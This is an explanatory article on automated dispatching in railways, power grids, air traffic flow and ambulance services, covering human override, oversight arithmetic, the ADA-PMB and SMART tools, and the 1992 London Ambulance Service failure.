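# Autonomous AI dispatching in safety-relevant operations: failure modes and human override

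## What changes when a dispatching system acts instead of advising

Dispatching means assigning and timing the movements or output of vehicles, crews or machines during live operation. It includes deciding which train takes a junction first, which ambulance answers a call, and how many megawatts a power station produces for the next five minutes. Planners set timetables and rosters in advance, and dispatchers deal with the delays and breakdowns that follow. Because operations continue while dispatchers decide, a decision that comes ten minutes late has consequences of its own. Railways, air traffic services, ambulance services, electricity grids, data centres and driverless taxi fleets all need dispatching, and software now does part of it.

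An *advisory system* is software whose output has no effect until a person acts on it. In *autonomous dispatching*, the software issues instructions without a person approving each one. If the person in the control room does nothing, the instruction takes effect, whether it is right or wrong. To prevent a wrong instruction from taking effect, that person has to notice it and step in.

### Two control rooms

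A US freight train dispatcher often manages hundreds of miles of track, according to *Freight Rail Dispatching Technology & Network Management* (2026), a short account from the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade body. The dispatcher plans operations, works with others to give each train a crew and locomotives, manages train movements, and schedules track time for maintenance gangs. Software combines train locations, track work and schedules in one live view. It also suggests routes, sequences trains and adjusts timings, and some tools model scenarios in advance. AAR has an interest in praising its members' staff, but the software's role in its account is clearly advisory, because the dispatcher makes the decision.

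Power grid dispatchers have less time to deliberate, because supply has to match demand at every instant. PJM, which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, keeps dispatchers on duty around the clock. Their algorithms calculate the state of the system within a minute and forecast demand two hours ahead. Every five minutes, PJM sends each plant an electronic signal with the number of megawatts it should be producing. Plants that ignore the signal may pay a penalty. If a plant breaks down, the dispatchers call on reserves, for instance by asking units running below full capacity to produce more.

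Engineers call the calculation behind such a signal economic dispatch. As IEEE's *Power generation dispatch* explains, the software divides the total load among the available generators so as to minimise fuel cost, typically for an interval of five to fifteen minutes. If plant *i* produces $P_i$ at a cost of $C_i(P_i)$ and total demand is $D$, the problem in its simplest form is

$$\min \sum_i C_i(P_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i P_i = D$$

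and at the solution every plant has the same incremental cost, $C_i'(P_i) = \lambda$, leaving aside plants already at their limits. The reason is simple. If one more megawatt for an hour costs $30 at one plant and $40 at another, shifting a megawatt to the cheaper plant saves $10, so the software keeps shifting until the gap closes.

This is ordinary optimisation without AI. Whether a dispatcher approves each run before the signal goes out is a separate choice about control-room organisation, and the plant receives the same number either way.

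### The protection layer, and the harm it cannot stop

A separate system beneath the dispatcher, the *protection layer*, blocks or stops dangerous states whatever the dispatcher orders. On a railway, its core is the interlocking, which ties the signals to the points (the movable rails that send a train one way or the other). A signal guarding points normally shows stop. According to *Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021), it clears only after the equipment has locked every set of points along the route in its proper position and locked out all conflicting moves. The same conditions apply whether a human operator or an automatic route-setting system requests the route.

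The underlying equipment also tends to fail safe. Many railways detect trains by running a current through the rails, which a train's axles short-circuit. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so the section reads as occupied and the signal stays at stop. Onboard equipment adds another check. In the United States, Positive Train Control can stop a train to prevent certain kinds of accidents caused by human error.

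All this supports letting software dispatch trains, since a bad routing decision should cause delays and not deaths, as long as the dispatcher cannot bypass the interlocking. Human dispatchers sometimes can, because railways let staff work around failed equipment. Pachl's list of valid authorities for a train movement includes a written or verbal instruction to pass a signal at stop, and a software dispatcher with the power to give that instruction could also bypass the interlocking.

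*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, distinguishes errors of commission, where a system acts wrongly, from errors of omission, where it fails to act when it should. A protection layer blocks some errors of commission but does very little about omission, because it cannot supply a good instruction that the system failed to give. For example, a railway interlocking meets all its conditions when every signal is at stop, even though no train moves.

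Ambulance dispatch has no equivalent of a railway interlocking. No device prevents a control room from sending a crew to the wrong address or leaving a call in a queue, and either error makes the patient wait longer.

Level crossings are a less obvious example. At some of them, the train's locked route controls the lights and barriers, so setting the route closes the road and the train's passage reopens it. If a dispatcher sets the route early and then delays the train, the road stays closed, possibly with an ambulance in the queue, even though all the safety equipment is working as designed.

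The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal is a harder case, though it involved conventional protective equipment, not AI dispatching. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, gives the sequence. At 12:32:57, 355 megawatts of generation disconnected around Granada. Nineteen seconds later, 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, and a second after that, 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces. Disconnecting a plant when the voltage climbs too high protects the plant, but some of these generators had been absorbing reactive power, the component of alternating current that raises voltage when there is too much of it. Without them, the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. By 12:33:21, Spain had lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco.

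Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when a grid is short of generation, activated in both countries but could not stop a collapse that came from overvoltage. Operators also had shunt reactors, which lower voltage, but they switched these by hand. About 58% of the Spanish reactor capacity was on at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. The panel found no single root cause, and many protection settings diverged from the rules or from what the grid needed. Even so, equipment that protects each plant separately does not guarantee supply to customers.

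Staff can also become overloaded. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that a continuous stream of alerts from AI decision support can overwhelm operators, who then respond late or misread what matters. An AI dispatcher that keeps trains apart and plants within their limits may still give its supervisors more work than they can handle, and the protection layer does not measure their workload.

### The steps from advice to autonomy

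"Automated" is too coarse a word for any of these systems. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Designers can automate each one to a different degree, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can combine a high level of one with a low level of another. The two control rooms above look like this:

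| Function | Freight rail | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Software combines train locations, track work and schedules | Dispatchers and software monitor the grid continuously |
| Analysing it | Tools model scenarios and show likely conflicts | Algorithms calculate system conditions within a minute |
| Selecting a decision | Software suggests, the dispatcher chooses | Software looks for the lowest-cost mix of plants |
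| Implementing the action | The dispatcher manages the movement | An electronic signal goes to the plants every five minutes |

Software is heavily involved in the top half of both columns, and the columns differ in the bottom half. Moving from advice to autonomy mostly means automating the bottom two rows, often years after people stopped doing the analysis by hand.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each choice mainly by its effect on human performance, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of wrong actions, because automation changes what the remaining people do and can give them new coordination work. Researchers dispute how well the scheme predicts those effects. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a fellow human-factors researcher that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that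 predictions often differ from real-life observations. The four functions are still useful for describing what a system does, but they are a weaker basis for forecasting how its operators will behave.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) applies similar thinking to railways, air traffic and power grids, and sets out three arrangements.

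In *AI-assisted full human control*, the AI gathers and integrates information and may even select options, but only the operator implements them. One example is GridOptions, a control-room tool that proposes ways for grid operators to relieve overloaded lines within the next 24 hours. It offers several plans with their advantages and drawbacks, so the operator has more to do than accept or reject a single answer.

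*Joint human-AI decision-making* lets the person and the AI system each observe, decide and act independently. It needs two-way communication about who is doing what, when and how. Without it, a conflict between two trains could go unresolved because the person assumed the system would handle it, or each could undo the other's fix.

Under *full AI-based control*, the AI supplies self-contained automatic functions that are simple enough for operators to understand from the outside, but the operator still combines them to complete a task. Ideally, nobody has to intervene inside the functions. If the system develops a fault, however, it must be able to drop to a lower level of automation that gives the operator the finest possible control. This is a *fallback*, a mode of operation for when the automatic system stops or fails. It is demanding because operators must run by hand functions that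 they have no reason to look inside during normal operation.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that the right choice among the three arrangements depends on the setting, and they do not suggest that everyone should progress through all three. They say GridOptions should stay in the advisory mode until it has shown enough reliability, robustness and explainability to justify trying another.

Control rooms and regulators more often use terms that describe the person's position. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can intervene. Sharma and Pursiainen consider this the crucial distinction, because approval is part of the decision and supervision is not. They add two positions. A human *out of the loop* has no routine part in operation, which they consider suitable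 for jobs like balancing load within milliseconds, where people are physically too slow. A human *in command* sets the goals, limits and thresholds within which the system operates.

An *override* is a person cancelling, replacing or stopping the system's decisions. Its value depends on the time between the decision and the damage. A controller may have minutes to cancel a train's route. The Iberian cascade went from the first major disconnection to the loss of the cross-border lines in 24 seconds, so nobody could have intervened in time, even with the authority to do so.

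### What "agentic" adds

Autonomous dispatching does not require an AI agent, since an automatic route-setting system can request routes by following fixed rules. An *AI agent*, or "agentic" system, is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions over several steps. However, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition and organised the field around five dimensions: interaction with an environment, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency of memory and intent over time. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, is stricter and requires a large language model that keeps information from one interaction to the next, makes multi-step plans, uses external tools, and acts without human approval of each step.

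Economic dispatch software solves the same form of problem every five minutes and returns a list of megawatt values. An engineer can say in advance what kind of output it will produce, though not whether the values will be good. By contrast, an AI agent told to clear a backlog on a busy railway line might reorder the trains, message a crew, ask the maintenance team to give back a section of track early, and revise the plan if the team refuses. It can take any action its tools allow. The interlocking still checks the agent's route requests, but not its messages to the crew or the maintenance team. A mistaken assumption at the second step can also affect every later step. However, an agent may cope with an odd situation for which the optimiser has no variable.

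A more capable agent need not have more autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent can do, and defines it by how far the agent operates without its user. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly separates what an agent can do from what it is authorised to do, and sets out five levels. At the middle level, an agent carries out multi-step work under supervision, and people can interrupt and reverse that work. At the top level, the organisation has delegated operational authority to the agent. The corresponding limit for a dispatching system is its *operating envelope*, the conditions and range of actions within which it may act on its own. For example, the system might be allowed to dispatch timetabled trains in normal weather but not to instruct a train to pass a signal at stop.

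When a situation falls outside the envelope, the system, or a monitor watching it, has to pass the decision to a person. This is called *escalation*, and it works only if something detects that the boundary is near. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a six-level scale on which a level 2 agent completes well-defined sub-tasks, while a level 3 agent also recognises when a situation exceeds its competence and hands over. The paper places its own agents at level 2. They sent email and managed files, which is very different from dispatching trains, so the result is little evidence of how often a dispatching agent would miss its limits. It does suggest testing separately whether an agent recognises its limits, since an agent can be good at the task without this ability.

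### A million decisions a day

The obvious safeguard is to have people check everything. Some illustrative arithmetic shows how far that goes. Suppose a system makes one million dispatch decisions a day, about 12 a second, and a person needs 30 seconds to review each:

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 30 \text{ s} = 30{,}000{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 8{,}333 \text{ hours} \approx 1{,}042 \text{ eight-hour shifts}$$

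That is 347 people reviewing at all times, without breaks. An organisation with that many qualified reviewers would have little need for the software. The volume is plausible. PJM calculates prices for more than 1,000 points on its grid every five minutes, or over 288,000 prices a day. These are prices, not instructions, but they show how quickly a five-minute cycle adds up.

Even a system that errs only once in 100,000 decisions makes about ten errors a day if it makes a million decisions a day. If the errors are independent, the daily count usually stays close to ten and exceeds twenty on roughly one day in 600. The errors occur in different places and at different times, so a spare track, a reserve generator or the next ambulance can often absorb them. One error may still kill somebody, but scattered errors rarely use up all the reserves at once.

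In a *common-cause failure*, one cause makes many decisions, vehicles or backup systems fail together. A wrong map update might produce ten thousand bad ambulance assignments, and sending the second-nearest ambulance doesn't help if its route comes from the same map. The Iberian disconnections were failures of this kind, because rising voltage reached many plants within seconds. Learned systems are also vulnerable, because every copy of a model has the same flaws.

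An average error rate doesn't show whether errors are spread out or clustered. At a million decisions a day, a system that makes ten errors every day and one that makes 10,000 errors on one day in a thousand both average one error per 100,000 decisions. If the bad days arrive at random, a year-long trial of the second system has about a 69% chance of recording no errors. Backups can also fail together. Two checks that each miss one fault in a hundred will together miss one in ten thousand if they fail independently, but the second adds almost nothing if both read the same faulty data.

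Since people cannot review every decision, they review samples and exceptions. One person spending 30 seconds on each decision can review 960 in an eight-hour shift. If those 960 are a random sample of the day's million decisions, and ten of the million are scattered errors, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 1%. If there are ten thousand errors, the sample would contain nine or ten on average, and the chance that it contains none is about one in 15,000. Sampling is therefore nearly useless for finding rare independent errors, but fairly good at revealing a common cause that produces many. This assumes that the reviewer recognises wrong decisions and stays alert, which experiments on human vigilance give reason to doubt.

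The system also issues decisions faster than a person can review them. If the ten thousand bad decisions come one after another, they all go out in less than 15 minutes. A reviewer who starts on the first one and spots the fault in the usual 30 seconds is already 347 decisions behind.

Reviewing only exceptions uses people's time better. If a filter flags one decision in a thousand, the day's 1,000 cases take 8.3 hours to review, about one person's shift. But reviewers then see only what the filter flags, so a wrong decision that looks ordinary will pass. When the filter does catch a common-cause failure, it may flag ten thousand decisions in a quarter of an hour, which would take 83 hours to review. Nobody can cancel that many one at a time, so the supervisor needs a control that stops the whole system or narrows its operating envelope, and a fallback that can carry the traffic afterwards.

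## Systems that only recommend: German train dispatching and US air traffic flow

An advisory system avoids the worst of this problem, because a recommendation that nobody reads has no effect. Two large transport networks use such systems. DB InfraGO, which manages the tracks of Germany's national railway, has piloted a dispatching assistant called ADA-PMB since 2020. On 10 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expanded SMART, a tool that suggests routes and departure times for flights, to the whole country. In both cases a person formally makes every decision, but it is harder to establish how much that person really decides.

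### How ADA-PMB reaches a recommendation

In German train control, a signaller sets the routes in a small area and is responsible for safety there. A dispatcher watches a longer corridor, decides the order of the trains, and phones the signallers with instructions. Zieger and Richta (2025) explain in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* that software could already find conflicts between trains, but dispatchers resolved them from experience.

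The operations centres supply ADA-PMB with a detailed track map showing every signal and stopping point, the current track closures, the timetable, the trains' latest position reports, and the routes that the interlocking has already set. From these it builds a snapshot of the traffic and works out which routes and speed profiles (patterns of accelerating and braking) each train could follow. Every train must be able to stop at each main signal and start again, so even one stretch between two signals allows ten profiles in Zieger and Richta's example.

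The program looks for trains that need the same piece of track at the same time, trains that are off schedule, and trains whose planned path runs over closed track. It ignores conflicts over crews and rolling stock, such as a driver due on two trains at once, partly because it lacks the data.

It then resolves all the conflicts in its area together. Simpler methods settle them two trains at a time, and each fix can cause another conflict further down the line. In simplified form, ADA-PMB solves

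$$\min \sum_i \sum_s w_i \, d_{i,s}$$

where $d_{i,s}$ is the delay of train *i* at customer stop *s* and $w_i$ is the train's priority. The constraints cover running times, the order of trains on each section and the technical rules for safe operation. The plan usually looks 20 minutes ahead, since too much changes after that.

ADA-PMB uses the solver's plan only if the solver proves within 60 seconds that the plan is within 10% of the best possible one. For example, if the best plan found has 100 minutes of weighted delay, the solver must have proved that no plan has less than 90. Otherwise, ADA-PMB makes no new recommendations and the dispatcher continues without its help.

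The German system mostly uses conventional optimisation. Zieger and Richta decided against a purely learned system because its choices are hard to explain, nobody can prove they are the best, and DB InfraGO has a legal duty to treat competing train companies equally. When the previous run offers no useful starting point for a train, a learned model predicts the train's speed profile, which the solver receives as a hint. In slides for a railway technology colloquium, Richta (2025), who heads the responsible team, puts the performance gain at up to about 10%. The solver can discard a bad hint, a check that a purely learned dispatcher would lack, so a mistake by the learned model mainly wastes solving time.

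A train at 160 km/h covers about 2.7 km while the solver runs, so the program checks the finished plan against the trains' latest positions before turning it into recommendations, such as letting one train overtake another or moving a train to a different track. The recommendations appear in a separate window beside the control system. Each one shows the trains involved, the place and the time left to act, and has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for anonymous feedback.

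Large networks need several copies of the program because one copy can solve only a limited area in a minute. Neighbouring copies exchange results but run at different times. If one copy plans for a train to overtake another near the boundary, the neighbouring copy may need several runs to account for it. Until then, its advice can be based on a train order that no longer applies.

### What the Frankfurt pilot measured

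The best figures are for recommendations around Frankfurt on which train should go first where lines merge. Richta counts 7,183 cases in which the trains followed the recommendation and 3,048 in which they did not, an acceptance rate of about 70%. Trains that followed it gained an average of about 100 seconds against the timetable. The effect was largest at Hanau West and weak at Frankfurt's main station. Richta and Deutsch (2024), in *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn*, had already reported the same 70% and 100 seconds, so the result probably predates the newer pilots.

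Saving a hundred seconds matters on a crowded line, but the comparison isn't an experiment, because dispatchers chose which recommendations to follow. They may have rejected some because they knew of trouble ahead that would have delayed the trains in either order. The 70% also appears to measure whether trains ran in the recommended order. If so, it includes cases where dispatchers chose that order without looking at the window.

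The published solving times of under 60 seconds for mixed traffic and under 30 seconds for suburban railways are targets. According to Zieger and Richta, a typical quality goal is for 90% of peak-time runs to get within the 10% margin. A system that met this goal could still leave dispatchers without fresh advice in one in ten peak-time runs.

### From a phone call to a button

At present, a dispatcher has to read the recommendation, find the trains in the control system, assess the proposal, and phone the signaller. Zieger and Richta concede that staff therefore leave recommendations unused, especially when conflicts accumulate, which is the situation DB InfraGO built the tool for.

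The company plans to put ADA-PMB inside the control system. A warning sign will mark a conflict, and clicking it will show the proposed solution. If the dispatcher accepts, the proposal will go to the signaller's screen, where the signaller can also accept or reject it. The two will need to talk only if they disagree. This depends on a new control system called PRISMA, and Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* gives the end of 2027 as the target date.

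Today, following a recommendation takes a search and a phone call, while ignoring it takes no effort. With the new screens, accepting and rejecting will each take one click, so acceptance will probably rise for both good and bad recommendations. The phone call also gives the signaller an easy chance to mention a problem, such as a door fault on a train. A reject button still allows that objection, but someone has to think of raising it without a call to prompt them.

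In a pilot between Munich and Lindau that began in March 2025, signallers are using ADA-PMB for the first time on stretches that no dispatcher monitors. In Richta's diagram of the intended workflow, recommendations for such stretches go straight to the signaller, who checks that they are safe and carries them out. A person still approves each one, so this remains an advisory system. But the workflow does not include a dispatcher, whose job is to compare train orders along a whole corridor, and the signaller's check concerns safety, much of which the interlocking enforces anyway. However, these stretches already had no dispatcher, and a signaller with a corridor-wide plan may well do better than one without.

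### SMART and the people between it and the controllers

The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the tool as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems, mainly before flights depart. SMART deals with traffic flow, meaning how many flights head for the same airspace or airport at the same time. Air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping individual aircraft apart.

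The system combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, airline schedules, airport capacity and controller staffing. It forecasts where congestion will form, suggests routes and departure times, and updates both throughout the day. According to Davis (2026), in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, it uses predictive machine learning, not generative AI. The developer, Boston-based Air Space Intelligence, already sells similar software to airlines and won a 12-year contract worth about $875 million.

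According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington analyse the system's output and send recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre forwards them to individual air traffic facilities, where local management decides whether to use them.

The FAA began using SMART on 21 September 2026 at the three main airports around Washington. On 10 November it extended the tool to all 22 centres that handle high-altitude traffic. By then, the FAA said, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four reroutes a day, few enough for staff to examine with great care, so the trial is a poor guide to how they will cope with national volumes. The count of 180 also omits the suggestions that reviewers rejected, so it cannot be compared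 with Frankfurt's 70%.

### The dispute over SMART

At the launch, the controllers' union said it had not helped design, test or introduce the system and so could not judge its effect on controllers (WWNO, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026). On 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers wrote to the FAA asking it to pause. In their letter (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), they relayed accounts that frontline staff had heard of the launch only days ahead or not at all. They also asked for the safety evaluations and training records, and warned of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations, particularly when they are overworked.

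Four days later, 23 House Democrats requested an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, the lawmakers feared that SMART could interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". They also objected to testing it in some of the country's most congested airspace.

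A forecasting system can produce a plausible forecast that is badly wrong, and such an error is as hard to spot as a hallucination. That term is probably the wrong one for forecasts, though, since it usually refers to language models making up facts.

Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, said in an interview in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, "The machine never makes a decision." He said the software does the computation and a human traffic manager decides whether to take the recommendation. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, has called the tool essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers stay in charge. Both are right about who holds the authority, but their statements don't address the lawmakers' questions about training and workload, which concern how well people use that authority.

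The national expansion came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. According to Davis, officials said that testing, training and assessments came first. At a House hearing on 1 December, FAA head Bryan Bedford said the agency was still validating SMART with airlines. A congressman pressed him for the benchmarks that would show the tool was ready to expand, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. Bedford pointed to a safety officer on the project and to SMART's separation from controllers' systems but named no specific benchmark, so it is unclear what result could have stopped the expansion.

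Three days after the expansion, a communications failure grounded flights across the country. Some people suspected SMART, but Bedford's testimony, reported in Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), traced the failure to a contractor who was installing network equipment in Arkansas. The outage still led lawmakers to ask, sensibly, how air traffic control would stay reliable if SMART itself failed, according to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*. While SMART only runs alongside the older systems, staff can presumably go back to planning without it, though that gets harder once they have stopped practising.

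### One bad recommendation in each system

Suppose a regional train is standing at Hanau while an express approaches from behind. ADA-PMB recommends sending the regional train first, but the regional train's driver is still aboard another train that is running late, and the program has no crew data. The solver's proof doesn't reveal the problem because it applies only to the facts in the model. The comparison with the latest positions doesn't reveal it either, because the regional train is where it should be.

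The dispatcher may know about the driver and ignore the advice, or the signaller may know and object by phone. If neither catches the problem, the signaller sets the route and the express waits at a red signal behind a train that cannot leave. The interlocking does not prevent this, because it is safe. The express loses several minutes, until somebody notices or a later run produces a different order from the position reports. On a stretch without a dispatcher, only the signaller could have caught the mistake beforehand.

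Suppose a faulty weather feed leads SMART to place a line of storms too far north, and SMART suggests moving forty flights onto a southern route. The specialists, the command centre and local management can each stop this. But the second and third reviews add little if those reviewers trust the first without checking for themselves, or if all three use the same faulty weather data.

Past that point, airlines may still notice, since they file the flight plans. Controllers would keep the aircraft apart, as the interlocking does for trains, but controllers can be overloaded. They would have forty extra flights to steer around a storm, and the agency is already short thousands of certified controllers. Some flights would hold or divert. Bedford told the House about a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing nineteen flights bound for one Washington airport to divert.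 He was arguing, perhaps rightly, for SMART's better forecasts, but the incident also gives an idea of the disruption when everyone plans from the same wrong information.

If staff accept nearly every recommendation, these chains of review only delay the software's decisions. A single bad forecast or a track closure missing from the data can then spoil many decisions in a row, each approved by a person. If staff ignore the tool, its mistakes do no harm, but the network runs as it did before. This is the safer way for an advisory system to fail, but it wastes the tool, particularly in Germany, where staff skip the advice most when traffic is worst.

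### When advice becomes a decision

The acceptance rate alone cannot show whether people are really deciding. Take 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are bad. One dispatcher accepts the 950 good ones and rejects the 50 bad ones. Another clicks "accept" 95% of the time without reading. Both have an acceptance rate of 95%, but the second lets through 47 or 48 of the bad ones. The useful comparison is between

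$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{good}) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\text{accept} \mid \text{bad})$$

If the two are equal, the person's approval carries no information about the recommendation, and the system is autonomous in practice even if its official role is only to recommend.

By this standard the Frankfurt figures are ambiguous. Dispatchers rejected the advice in three cases out of ten, so they were not approving everything, but it is unknown whether they rejected the right three. Taken at face value, the 100 seconds suggest that their rejections made trains later on average. A manager who reads the figures that way will want a higher acceptance rate, and dispatchers who have to justify every rejection will reject less advice, including advice they would be right to reject.

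Reviewers also need enough time and knowledge to form their own view. Richta and Deutsch list the loss of expertise among the problems that dispatching faces, as experienced staff leave and skilled replacements are scarce. This shortage is a good reason to build an assistant, but it also means that some future reviewers will have learned the job with the assistant's answers already on the screen, and they may struggle to say what they would have done without it.

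In the US system, a recommendation can become an instruction as it passes from Washington to local staff. SMART makes suggestions to specialists in Washington, and local managers can still decline them. Once the managers accept a suggestion, their staff receive it as a management decision. In their letter of 9 October, the lawmakers ask how much weight staff must give a recommendation, whether they can override it after local leadership has accepted it, and how the FAA records such overrides.

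Both systems still require a person to approve each recommendation. If a later version carried out each recommendation unless a person objected within 30 seconds, it would be autonomous dispatching by definition, even with the same two buttons on the screen. People could also gradually stop judging the recommendations while still pressing "accept". The procedures would not change, and the shift would be much harder to notice. DB InfraGO cannot detect it from anonymous thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but could do so with the planned buttons if it logs every acceptance and rejection and later checks which recommendations were bad.

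## The London Ambulance Service's automatic dispatch system of 1992

At 07:00 on Monday 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service began using software to choose ambulances for emergencies across the whole city, and it abandoned the system the following afternoon. The software followed fixed rules and had no learned components. Staff still had to approve its choices, as in Germany and at the FAA, but managers had just removed most of what staff needed to disagree with them.

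The fullest account is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). The authority oversaw the ambulance service and set the inquiry's terms. *Organisational Culture and Information Systems Implementation* (McGrath, 2003) recounts MPs' later complaints that the authority had an interest in a report that did not dwell on its own failings. However, McGrath's interviews with control-room staff largely support the inquiry's account of how the dispatching failed.

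### Paper forms and a conveyor belt

The service took 2,000 to 2,500 calls a day. A control assistant wrote each call on a form, found the location in a map book and put the form on a conveyor belt. At the other end, a colleague checked for duplicate calls and passed the form to the allocator for one of three divisions of London.

The allocator kept a tray called an activation box, with a slot for each ambulance. According to McGrath, an empty slot meant the crew was at its station, a form facing forwards meant it was on its way to a patient, and a form facing backwards meant it was returning. The allocator picked an ambulance, and a colleague phoned its station or radioed the crew.

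National standards allowed three minutes for all this. The process was slow, and spotting duplicates relied on memory. But an allocator could correct the tray by turning a form around, and a crew could immediately correct its location by radio.

### What the software decided

The system tracked ambulances by radio, and crews pressed buttons on an onboard terminal to report their status, such as at the scene or available. The dispatch program searched for the nearest ambulance recorded as available. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call taker could accept the program's proposal, and the order went to the crew's terminal or to a printer at the station. Simple cases might take less than a minute.

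Human allocators chose the ambulance only when the program found none within 11 minutes. Other staff handled exception messages, which the program produced when events did not match its records, such as when a crew took a different vehicle from the one the program had ordered.

Call takers had the least operational experience in the room, so they had little basis for refusing the system's proposals. The design also assumed that they would rarely refuse. The inquiry team noted that regular second-guessing would impair the system's performance, so its information had to be complete, accurate and up to the minute. Because refusals were so unlikely, the system in practice dispatched simple calls autonomously.

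### Nine months of warnings

Managers had planned to introduce the whole system at once on 8 January 1992, but the software wasn't ready, so they introduced it in pieces over the following months. The trials showed how poor the data was. The program failed to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet because of an error in a formula, which the suppliers didn't fix until October. McGrath's interviewees remembered that the map showed one ambulance in a reservoir for three weeks. Another ambulance was being repaired in the headquarters workshop when the program proposed it as the nearest vehicle to a call.

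Staff could work around such errors because they still had printed forms and activation boxes. They corrected vehicle statuses by hand and overrode bad dispatch proposals, although running the manual and automatic systems together was exhausting.

On 26 October, managers removed the paper and the boxes. They rearranged the control room, separated allocators from radio operators, merged the three divisions into one London-wide operation, and told staff to use only the ambulances that the program proposed. The software behaved as it had in the preceding weeks, which is fairly good evidence that the earlier human corrections had kept the system working. But because so much changed that morning, nobody can say how much each change contributed to the failure.

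### How the errors fed on themselves

Few calls came in at seven in the morning, and staff could cope with the errors. As calls increased, the program had the wrong position or status for more and more ambulances, because some crews failed to press a button in the rush of an incident, some were in radio black spots, and the data channel jammed at busy times. The program then sent several ambulances to one patient, or sent a distant one while a nearer one was free, which left fewer ambulances for the next call.

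The program also put some calls back on the waiting list even though a crew was already dealing with them, because the ambulance had not gone through the expected sequence of statuses. Each mismatch produced an exception message, and messages that nobody dealt with produced more. The growing queues slowed the computers. New messages pushed older ones off the top of the screen, and the program did not rank them by urgency, so trivial messages could push out one about a patient with no ambulance.

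Meanwhile, people rang again to ask where their ambulance was. There were too few call takers, and they had to answer these calls as well as new emergencies. Crews arrived late and faced the public's anger. The inquiry team thought the crews' frustration may have led some to press buttons in the wrong order or take a different vehicle, which made the data even worse.

```
Wrong vehicle position or status
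        ↓
Wrong, duplicate or late ambulance
        ↓
Exception messages and repeat calls
        ↓
Slower computers and busier staff
        ↓
Fewer corrections
        ↓
More wrong positions and statuses (back to the top)
```

A small model with invented numbers shows why such a loop can seem harmless and then run away. Let $x_t$ be the number of wrong vehicle records at the start of a quarter of an hour. Each leads to $g$ new errors on average during that time, and staff correct $c$ of them:

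$$x_{t+1} = (1+g)\,x_t - c$$

The errors die out if $x_t$ is below $c/g$ and multiply if it is above. With $g = 0.2$ and $c = 10$, the threshold is 50, so a control room with 40 wrong records recovers. If staff can correct only four records every 15 minutes, the threshold falls to 20, and the same 40 errors multiply. The situation in London was probably worse, because staff made fewer corrections as their workload rose.

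### Where an override could have cut the loop

The best time to intervene was after a record went wrong but before the order went to the ambulance. Someone had to check with the crew, correct the record and choose an ambulance again. Allocators had been doing this until the previous week, but on 26 October they were under instructions to keep voice radio to a minimum. This reduced the load on the radio channels, and more electronic orders got through. But without conversations, nobody corrected the wrong and duplicate orders, and the inquiry team found that this cancelled out the benefit.

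Staff did intervene at other points, with poor results. Somebody cleared the queue of exception messages to speed up the computers, which probably increased the number of incidents with no ambulance, presumably because some of the deleted messages concerned real patients. When an allocator selected an ambulance on the screen, the program blocked everyone else from using that ambulance, so an allocator who spent several minutes trying to reach a crew kept their ambulance out of service for that time.

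Stopping automatic allocation altogether was the intervention that worked. It came on the afternoon of 27 October, at least 29 hours after automatic allocation had started. Staff still used the software to take calls, but they printed the details and contacted the nearest station, which could choose the ambulance to send. Managers added call takers to each shift. This fallback ran reasonably well for a week, partly because staff had worked in much the same way only days earlier.

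### Calls, delays and deaths

Virginia Bottomley, the health secretary, told the House of Commons that "exceptional circumstances" had caused the failures (Hansard, 1992). Tech Monitor reported at the time that on the Monday the service had received 600 more emergency calls than its usual 2,300.

The inquiry team found no evidence of unusual demand. On each of the two days, the service carried fewer emergency patients than its daily average for October. Once the team adjusted for the extra repeat calls, the number of calls was only 6% above average. The surge in calls was largely a result of the failure, but a manager watching only the call count would have mistaken the failure for a busy day.

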